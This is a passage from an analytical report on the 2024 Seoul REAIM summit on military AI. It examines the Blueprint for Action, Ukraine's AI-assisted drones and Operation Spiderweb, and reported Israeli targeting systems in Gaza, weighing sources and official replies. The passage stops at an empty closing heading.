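# The wars in Ukraine and Gaza in the debates at the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI

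## The Seoul summit and its Blueprint for Action

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments take part alongside companies, universities and civil society groups. The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 and produced a 20-paragraph document, the Blueprint for Action, which 61 states endorsed. Endorsement expresses political support but creates no legal duty.

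When the delegates met, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, was in its third year. A peace conference in Switzerland that June had gone ahead without Russia, as ICTJ's *78 countries at Swiss Conference Agree Ukraine's Territorial Integrity Must Be Basis* (2024) recorded. Israel's war with Hamas in Gaza, which followed the attacks of 7 October 2023, was eleven months old. Both wars supplied examples for the debate on military AI. Ukraine was bringing AI-enabled drones into service, which are uncrewed aircraft that use AI for at least one task, such as navigating or following a target. In Gaza, Israel was reportedly using a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants and another called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets.

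### From The Hague to Seoul

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM together. They wanted a broader discussion than the existing talks among states on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and they leave out most military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis, logistics and software that helps commanders decide.

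The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, drew some 2,000 delegates and ended with a Call to Action (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, 2023). Fifty-seven states supported it, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The call has 25 points, most of them general (REAIM, 2023). Its supporters concede that they cannot foresee all the effects of military AI, invite states to write national strategies, and ask for more research and dialogue. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission of experts to clarify what counts as military AI and how states might govern it. To prepare for Seoul, the organisers held regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago in the first half of 2024, and an online one for Europe and North America.

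South Korea's foreign and defence ministries ran the Seoul meeting, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya sent their defence ministers, and the United Kingdom sent a senior defence official, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Diplomats call such a meeting "1.5-track" because officials and private participants attend together.

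*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a programme of three plenary panels, 47 breakout sessions and two rounds of talks by technical and industry experts. The plenary panels dealt with AI's effect on international peace and security, the responsible application of AI, and its future governance. On the second day, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired a roundtable where government representatives gave their national views, and the closing session that followed adopted the Blueprint.

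Korean companies demonstrated and promoted their products in the hotel lobby during the summit. Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found it uncomfortable that experts inside were measuring progress on governance in years while companies just outside the doors were selling the systems under discussion. Brianna Rosen, who moderated a panel at the summit, reported Drew's remark in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024).

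### What the endorsing states agreed

The Blueprint's three parts correspond to the three plenaries. Paragraphs 1 to 6 concern peace and security, paragraphs 7 to 12 the responsible use of AI, and paragraphs 13 to 20 future governance. The Blueprint names no country or war (REAIM 2024). Its closest reference is to "the complex dynamics of global and regional conflicts" in paragraph 3.

In paragraph 2 of the Blueprint, the endorsing states recognise that military AI may help forces understand a situation better and act more precisely, which can help them apply humanitarian law and protect civilians. In paragraph 3 they recognise risks, some of them unforeseeable. Design flaws, biased data or algorithms, and deliberate misuse can cause harm, and AI may also contribute to an arms race, lead to miscalculation or escalation, or lower the threshold for conflict. Both a government that thinks a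 system will spare civilians and a critic who opposes that system can therefore cite the Blueprint in support of their position.

Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint lists applications that deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, AI-enabled decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The next two paragraphs cover weapons of mass destruction, human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, and keeping dangerous capabilities away from irresponsible actors.

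The second part opens with the law. Under paragraph 7, states must develop, deploy and use AI in accordance with international law, including, where they apply, the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. Paragraph 9 then gives six principles, which the text describes as not exhaustive. In plain words:

- **9(a)** AI applications should be ethical and centred on people.
- **9(b)** Armed forces must apply AI in line with national and international law.
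- **9(c)** Humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of AI, and can never hand that responsibility to a machine.
- **9(d)** AI applications need to be reliable and trustworthy, with safeguards that reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those that come from bias.
- **9(e)** People need to stay appropriately involved in developing, deploying and using AI, and this includes measures for human judgement and control over the use of force.
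- **9(f)** The personnel concerned should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what an AI system produces.

What 9(e) requires depends largely on the word "appropriate", which the Blueprint does not define. The Blueprint sets no minimum time for a person to check a target, does not list decisions that a person must make, and does not prohibit any type of weapon. Rosen judged that the principles reflect the lowest common denominator among the participants.

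Paragraph 11 encourages states to develop effective legal review procedures and to exchange good practices. These reviews originate in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. RSIS notes that few countries have the capacity to carry out such reviews, and that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is harder to isolate and assess than a missile. The Blueprint offers no guidance on whether an army that updates its targeting software needs to conduct a new review.

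The Blueprint's endorsers committed to little. They often "affirm", "recognize", "stress" and "encourage", but they "commit" in only three places: to further discussions on measures such as testing, oversight and training (paragraph 10), to cooperation on building expertise (paragraph 16), and to continued dialogue (paragraph 20). None of these commitments would oblige a government to change or withdraw a system already in use.

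Even so, the Blueprint goes further than its predecessor, the Call to Action, which already covered human responsibility, human oversight and bias in data. The Blueprint also mentions humanitarian law by name, legal reviews and nuclear weapons, and lists applications for special attention. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the 2023 meeting had been more about shared understanding and that states were now moving towards action, as Joyce Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

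### Two kinds of system and three legal duties

Paragraph 4 lists weapons and decision-support systems together, but the difference between them matters for both wars. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A person decides to launch it and may limit where and for how long it searches, but nobody picks the particular vehicle or soldier it strikes.

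A decision-support system analyses data from many sources and produces a recommendation, for instance that a certain man is a militant or that a certain building is a command post. A person then decides whether to act on it, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. Lavender and Gospel, as journalists have described them, are systems of this kind. The software on Ukraine's drones varies more in what it does, from holding a course to following a target that the pilot has chosen.

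ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) distinguishes between autonomous weapons, whose misidentifications cause harm directly, and decision-support systems, whose errors cause harm only indirectly. The person who decides whether to act on a system's recommendation is supposed to catch its errors, and how well they do so depends on their working conditions. An officer with time, independent information and the authority to refuse can reject a bad recommendation, but one who has learned to trust the software and has a long list to get through may approve it with hardly a glance, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Although a human still formally makes every choice, the decision-support system's effects are then close to those of an autonomous weapon.

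The risks of autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in other ways. Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets where jamming has cut communications, which is a large part of their military appeal. ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* warns that AI also makes users more likely to be unable to understand, predict and control such a weapon. Decision-support systems appeal to commanders because they can combine vast amounts of data in seconds, but that speed increases the number of recommendations that people have to check.

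International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers both kinds of system because it applies to every means and method of warfare. Three of its duties, which the ICRC names in its guidance on military AI, are central to the Ukrainian and Israeli cases.

The first duty is **distinction**, which requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Software can misidentify targets when its training data do not match the place where it is used. The ICRC gives the example of a system that looks for temporary command centres and mistakes a peaceful religious or cultural gathering for enemy activity because its data did not reflect local customs.

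Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. This has to be judged for each strike at the time, and correctly identifying the target does not settle it. For example, a system may correctly identify a man as a fighter without establishing how many other people are in the house.

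The duty of **precautions** requires attackers, before they strike, to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Under this duty, the time a person spends on each recommendation is a legal matter as well as a technical one.

### Which states endorsed the Blueprint

The states that matter most to the two wars took quite different positions on the REAIM documents.

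| State | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Did not attend | Endorsed |
| Russia | No invitation | No invitation |
| Israel | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) and other outlets reported. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) confirms that Russia was not invited, for the second time in a row. The Japan Times (2024) counted Russia among the participants that refused to back the text, but this appears to be a mistake.

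Israel attended the Seoul summit but chose not to sign the Blueprint for Action, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). Carnegie Council separately noted that Israel had endorsed neither REAIM document, nor a similar declaration on military AI led by the United States. Israel had also attended the summit in The Hague without signing, according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). Because Israel had taken the same position before the war in Gaza began, its refusal in Seoul is hard to attribute to the war alone. In 2025, Israel told the UN Secretary-General that it had since endorsed the American-led declaration and voted for a UN resolution on military AI.

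China did change its position. The day after the summit, its foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, confirmed that a delegation had attended and listed the principles it had presented, but she gave no reason for China not endorsing the Blueprint (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that observers suspect Beijing wants to be free to compete with the United States, and adds that China prefers to work through the UN. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from the Chinese government.

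Sources differ on how many countries attended, so the number of governments that attended without endorsing the Blueprint is uncertain. The Korea Times reported 90 countries on the opening day, and the South Korean foreign ministry later said "over 90 states". *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article on the news portal Daum, cited the ministry for 1,952 participants from 96 countries. The higher figure may include countries that sent only private participants, although an early Reuters report said all 96 were sending government representatives. If 96 governments attended and 61 endorsed the Blueprint, 35 did not. Most reports put that number at roughly 30, which fits a total just above 90.

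Ukraine is on the list of endorsers that the ministry released. It was the only one of the three states fighting the two wars to endorse the Blueprint.

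## Ukraine's AI-enabled drones as the summit's example

In his opening address to the summit on 9 September, South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said that in the war with Russia "an AI-applied Ukrainian drone functioned as David's slingshot", according to Reuters' *Summit to set AI military ‘blueprint’*. The comparison to the biblical David, who killed the giant Goliath with a stone from a sling, presented Ukraine as a small defender with a clever weapon. Kim then called military AI a "double-edged sword" that improves what armed forces can do but causes damage when people abuse it.

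Kim's comparison of military AI to a double-edged sword was repeated more widely than his comparison of a Ukrainian drone to a slingshot. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, in *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024), summarised his speech without mentioning the drone. The Korea Times also left it out and quoted his call for "thorough standards and norms". It did report that General Lee Young-soo, chief of staff of the South Korean air force, told the first plenary that AI had already transformed the battlefield in Ukraine and in the Israel-Hamas war.

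To explain the slingshot, Reuters wrote that Ukraine was introducing AI-enabled drones in the hope that they would overcome signal jamming and work in larger groups. Kim, by contrast, had described a drone as already proven. Reuters's wording closely follows a sentence in *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*, the agency's July dispatch from Kyiv (Hunder, 2024).

On the second day, government representatives called the Blueprint more action-oriented than the Call to Action. Joyce Lee wrote for Reuters that this was in keeping with developments such as Ukraine's AI-enabled drones. She paraphrased the officials, so it is unclear whether they mentioned the drones or she supplied the example herself.

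### How the drones work

Most strike drones that Ukraine builds are small, cheap aircraft that pilots fly by first-person view (FPV). A camera on the drone sends live video by radio to the pilot, who steers by hand until the drone hits the target and explodes.

The radio link is the drone's weak point. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting powerful signals on the same frequencies. Armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by November 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, as The Christian Science Monitor reported.

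Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, studied how Ukraine responded. She works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For its March 2025 report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, she interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that Russia's portable jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around whatever they protect, so the pilot tends to lose control just as the drone nears its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

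Terminal guidance is software that flies this last stretch. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, an attack goes as follows:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code to enable the targeting function and flies the drone towards the front by radio.
2. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
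3. The pilot searches the video feed for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock.
4. The software keeps the chosen point in view and steers the drone into it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections.

A similar module from a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target in the video while another flies the drone.

According to CSIS, the software can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away on average in combat, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. Both distances are far outside a 300-metre jamming bubble, so the drone no longer needs its pilot by the time it enters. But if jamming then cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack. The drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily its most vulnerable part.

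### What was in use in September 2024

People use "AI drone" for several other technologies, which were at different stages when the delegates met.

Autonomous navigation brings a drone to the target area. On long-range drones, an onboard computer compares the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite and terrain data, so the drone can find its way without GPS. A route may have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences. The best-known of these aircraft, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. According to CSIS, it flies parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly steers the final approach.

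In a swarm, drones exchange information and divide tasks among themselves. In July 2024, a Ukrainian company called Swarmer was developing software for this that would need a human only to approve strikes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukraine creates AI controlled war drones with limited human judgement*. That same month, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that long-range attacks sometimes involved a "swarm" of about 20 drones, some of which distracted or destroyed air defences on the way. The report, which Kyiv Post carried, also mentioned AI with human oversight for spotting threats and planning routes. Eight months later, however, Bondar found only small-scale experiments with drones that coordinate among themselves. The official was probably describing a large group of drones whose roles people had assigned.

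A drone that picks its own target would be an autonomous weapon. It would need software that recognises objects, which Ukrainian companies had. One of them, ZIR, makes a system that can detect tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Recognising an object is still a long way from deciding to attack it. In March 2025, Bondar told GZERO Media that "killer robots" were not in use in Ukraine, at least not yet (Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

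| Technology | What the software does | Who chooses the target | Ukraine in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Follows the target and flies the last stretch | The pilot | In use on a small share of drones |
| Autonomous navigation | Keeps to a course or route without GPS or a radio link | People, before or during the flight | In use, notably on long-range drones |
| Swarming | Lets drones share information and divide tasks | Software may propose, a person approves | In development |
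| Autonomous targeting | Finds, selects and attacks a target | The software | In development |

Terminal guidance was still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built. Other AI-equipped drones reached the front outside this purchase. In autumn 2024 a senior official told Reuters that Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to reach targets without a pilot's control, according to Euromaidan Press (*Reuters: Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones hit targets*). The drones Kim compared to a slingshot therefore existed, but nearly all of Ukraine's drones still depended on a pilot and a radio signal.

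### How much difference the software makes

In July 2024, before the summit, an official told Reuters that most FPV drone units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* reported that Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian technology accelerator, thought AI could raise the rate to 80%.

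Bondar put the success rate at about 10% to 20% without autonomous navigation, in which she includes terminal guidance, and 70% to 80% with it. She describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although her ranges imply a rate 3.5 to eight times as high. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots succeed 30% to 50% of the time without help, so the software would roughly double their rate. Novices gain far more, and they can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less.

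According to the same study, crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, a finding that Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) highlighted. These drone counts are consistent with the hit rates but add little independent support for them, because a crew needs on average a little over eight drones for each hit at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

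All these numbers come from people involved in the war, not from a controlled trial. Several of Bondar's interviewees in the armed forces and industry agreed on the hit rates, but the companies among them have an interest in selling the technology. In a later article for the US Army War College, Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50% to around 80%. These figures match the July 2024 forecast, so they may repeat it rather than confirm it.

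Figures from 2026 are higher but measure other things. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September that drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). His figure covers drones with and without AI. RFE/RL's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели. Цели украинской кампании middle strikes* reports that 86% of drones reached their targets in Ukraine's mid-range campaign, which strikes behind the front. Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI makes such strikes more effective, as Ukrinform's *ШІ проти ворожого тилу* (2026) reported, but the size of the effect cannot be calculated from the 86% without a comparable figure for drones that lack AI. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded in September that AI could navigate, recognise targets and correct a route under jamming, but could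 not yet fully replace the operator.

### What the slingshot left out

Kim's image had some basis in Ukraine's position. Russia has many more soldiers, and the Ukrainian officers and officials whom Bondar interviewed wanted machines to take over direct combat because Ukraine could not sustain the loss of people. A guidance module that costs less than $100 can help destroy a tank, which makes it good value for the weaker side.

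Russia and Ukraine were both producing FPV drones by the million in 2024, and both were developing AI targeting. Russia may even have gone further. The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses Bondar's later finding that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. If she is right, Russia, which Kim cast as Goliath, was the first of the two to take the step that most worries governments. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul had raised this concern at the same opening session, when he said that the summit would discuss how to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight. Reuters did not connect his remark to either army.

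The example also included little about mistakes. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which can fool recognition software as well as people. According to CSIS, fog, snow and darkness degrade the sensors, and even sophisticated algorithms perform poorly in dense towns. A label such as "minivan" does not show whether the people inside are soldiers. With terminal guidance, the pilot is supposed to determine that before locking on, using analogue video that is often poor.

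The example also left out civilian harm. EPIS Thinktank links 70% of civilian casualties in Ukraine's Kherson region to short-range drone attacks. The figure dates from after the summit and covers drones in general, so it is not evidence that AI increased the harm. It does show that the small drones in Kim's success story belong to a class of weapon that kills and injures many civilians.

In July, a Reuters report from Kyiv had cited a 2020 European Parliament research paper, which warned that such systems could violate humanitarian law and lower the threshold for war. Reuters' reports from Seoul reused the sentence about Ukraine's hopes but left out the warning. Readers could draw opposite lessons from the same facts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' effects on human rights, reposted the July report under a headline about limited human judgement and ethical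 concerns.

### Operation Spiderweb at the 2026 summit

By the time of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, Ukraine had supplied a more spectacular example. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SSU, attacked four Russian air bases with small drones that agents had smuggled into Russia inside wooden cabins on lorries. One base, in Siberia, was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SSU reported hitting 41 aircraft, while open-source estimates soon after the attack put the number destroyed or damaged at at least 22.

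Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, opened his speech in A Coruña, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), with this attack, which he called Operation Spiderweb. He said the 117 drones "had been trained with artificial intelligence to recognize strategic bombers" and added: "They navigated autonomously, identified their targets, and struck with precision." He mentions no pilot, and the drones he describes come close to being autonomous weapons.

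Ukrainian officials said the drones had many pilots. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on the day of the attack that it had used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". Vasyl Maliuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), recalled in the agency's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* that its best operators gathered at a control point to carry out the plan. UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that the operators sat in Kyiv and guided the drones over Russia's mobile phone network.

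AI also played a part, according to the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU). Its *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* describes AI algorithms combined with manual control. It reports that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with the target. The autopilot was ArduPilot, free software popular with hobbyists, which can hold a drone steady and fly it between waypoints. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) confirms that ArduPilot kept drones on course when pilots temporarily lost contact. Brekelmans's "navigated autonomously" is therefore true of some drones for part of the flight, though following waypoints is a much older and simpler technique than the word "AI" suggests.

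His claim that the drones identified their targets has weaker support. Ukrainian planners reportedly studied Soviet bombers in museums to find their weak points, and Bondar thinks pictures of the bombers were probably used to train image-recognition software. But her CSIS analysis, *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted autonomous strike. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also found no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final seconds, though he considers it possible. The defence publisher Janes judged that operators probably took manual control for the strike. Winberg writes in *We have the technology* that people on social media were quick to credit AI, but the SSU's own videos then showed pre-planned, GPS-assisted routes and pilots steering the drones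 onto the aircraft.

The public evidence thus suggests that people flew the drones, with an autopilot as a backup and perhaps some help in aiming. Ukraine has kept much of the technology secret, so later disclosures could still support Brekelmans's account. He was more cautious in the next part of the speech, where he warned that AI can misidentify targets, amplify errors and blur accountability, but he gave no wartime examples. Spiderweb was unlikely to provide one, since its targets were large military aircraft parked on air bases.

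## Israel's targeting systems in Gaza and how they entered the debate

The best-known allegations that military AI has misidentified targets concern Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from two investigations by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The investigations relied mainly on Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

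### How Gospel reportedly works

For *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends places to bomb, including the homes of people Israel suspects of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

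A person looks over each target before the attack, but a former intelligence officer said this need not take long. The target's file includes the number of civilians the strike is likely to kill. People, not the software, set the limit on that number. Under a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5", for example, the army could attack any target where it expected to kill five civilians or fewer.

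The Israeli military has spoken openly about how quickly its software produces targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war an AI-based "machine" produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the military named Habsora as a tool for producing targets quickly. A senior intelligence official said that it allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants.

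The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. In 2021 it attacked 1,500 in 11 days, about 136 a day, and intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets with military value. Software that continually generates new targets removes this limit.

Looser rules on what the army could bomb also lengthened the target list, according to +972 Magazine. In the first five days of the war, half of the 2,687 targets were "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings. Sources said the army hit these mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The article links Gospel most directly to homes, but Human Rights Watch (2024), an advocacy group that investigates abuses in war, cites media reports that the system also identifies power targets.

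### How Lavender reportedly works

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the existence of the Lavender targeting system in *‘Lavender’* (2024), a +972 Magazine article for which six intelligence officers described their work with AI-generated targets during the war.

According to these officers, in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after analysts had assembled the evidence on each man by hand. After the attacks of 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. There were tens of thousands of members, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

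The army trained Lavender to identify the characteristics of known militants. The system then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for those characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious characteristics included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

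Officers set the score at which someone became a target. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said they attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers. The length of the list kept changing, and B. said it peaked at 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but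 not a man using a militant's old phone. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said that militants often gave their phones to a son or an older brother, and that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when one of them entered his family's home. The air force then bombed the house. Three sources said the air force used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save more expensive ones.

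Two sources said that in the first weeks Israel's army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit dropped from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq, said the US limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. On several occasions Israel's army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. Those decisions show more about its tolerance for civilian deaths than about Lavender, which the army used mainly to find junior militants.

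Some of the officers defended the method. One argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior fighter and must accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### What the figures add up to

If Lavender marked 37,000 people with a 10% error rate, it marked 3,700 of them wrongly. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could do it in less than three eight-hour days.

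This arithmetic illustrates the scale of the process but is not an estimate of the deaths it caused, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer spoke of another 36,000 people "waiting" after a cancelled strike. Multiplying the full list by 15 to 20 civilians gives 555,000 to 740,000 deaths, but the total death toll in Gaza was a little over 30,000 when the article appeared.

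The inputs are also uncertain. A random sample of 300 names, for example, would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, so the number of people wrongly marked could be anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. If officers lowered the threshold after the test, the error rate probably rose. The test also depended on what counted as a link to Hamas. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers, so the test could have counted a civilian as correctly marked. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's account of his own work.

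The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which means it ended around the time the army approved automatic use of Lavender's list. Another said the list of people being tracked grew to tens of thousands some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Even +972 Magazine's own reporting therefore does not make clear how many strikes resulted from Lavender.

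### The Israeli military's reply

+972 Magazine shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent The Guardian a detailed reply and published it on the IDF website. The reply contradicts the officers on most of the main points.

| Issue | Officers' account | IDF reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people and marks suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence; the IDF does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist |
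| What the output means | Officers had to treat it almost as an order | It is not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack |
| Human check | For junior militants, only whether the target was a man | Analysts must verify each target independently |
| Civilian deaths | One limit for all suspected junior militants | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| Bombs | Unguided ones for junior militants | The clear majority are precision-guided, and aircraft systems help pilots drop the others accurately |

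The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a sentence that is missing from the IDF's website. In it, the military calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and says others reflect a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. A few days later, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani also defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

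Part of the disagreement arises because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A tired analyst may skip an independent check that a directive requires. But the officers also said that the army had approved the shortcut and the fixed limits on civilian deaths, which is incompatible with the IDF's account.

The denial that the IDF uses AI to identify militants is hard to reconcile with a lecture given in February 2023 by the head of AI at its Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or a system with the same underlying technology.

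The two sides may disagree less about bombs than they appear to. In December 2023 CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45% of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided. By that estimate about 55% were guided, which is a majority but hardly a "clear" one, and the share may have changed by April.

### What others could confirm

Human Rights Watch examined four Israeli tools using official statements, media reports, interviews and data that the military had put online, apparently by accident. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures and the number of attacks for each block. This resembled what journalists had reported about one of the four tools, which monitors evacuation through mobile phones. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that performs the function of "Where's Daddy?", but not its technical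 details. It could not document when and where the military used any of the tools, or how far the military combined them with other intelligence.

According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender probably relies on "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the software confirmed examples of one group, in this case suspected militants, and a much larger set of people whose status is unconfirmed. The software looks for people in the larger set who resemble the examples. Human Rights Watch objects that this method starts from suspicion, whereas the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. An unusual pattern of phone calls may justify investigating someone, but it does not establish that he is a fighter.

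*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to a use of AI that favoured speed over accuracy. It also cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Its author had first thought that Gospel played a limited role in targeting, but found that the later reports on Lavender challenged many such assumptions.

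The legal arguments depend largely on how officers used the tools. Human Rights Watch states that Israel would be violating the laws of war if its forces harmed civilians by acting on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny, and that such attacks could amount to war crimes. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 legal review. Such a review covers the system, but the danger in Gaza came from the number of targets and the pace at which officers had to deal with them. This limits what governments can expect from the legal reviews that the Blueprint encourages.

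Human Rights Watch states that neither system is an autonomous weapon. Fortune observed in April 2024 that coverage of AI in war focused on "Terminator-style" weapons. The reports on Lavender shifted attention to how carefully people check a system's recommendations.

### Gaza at the Seoul summit

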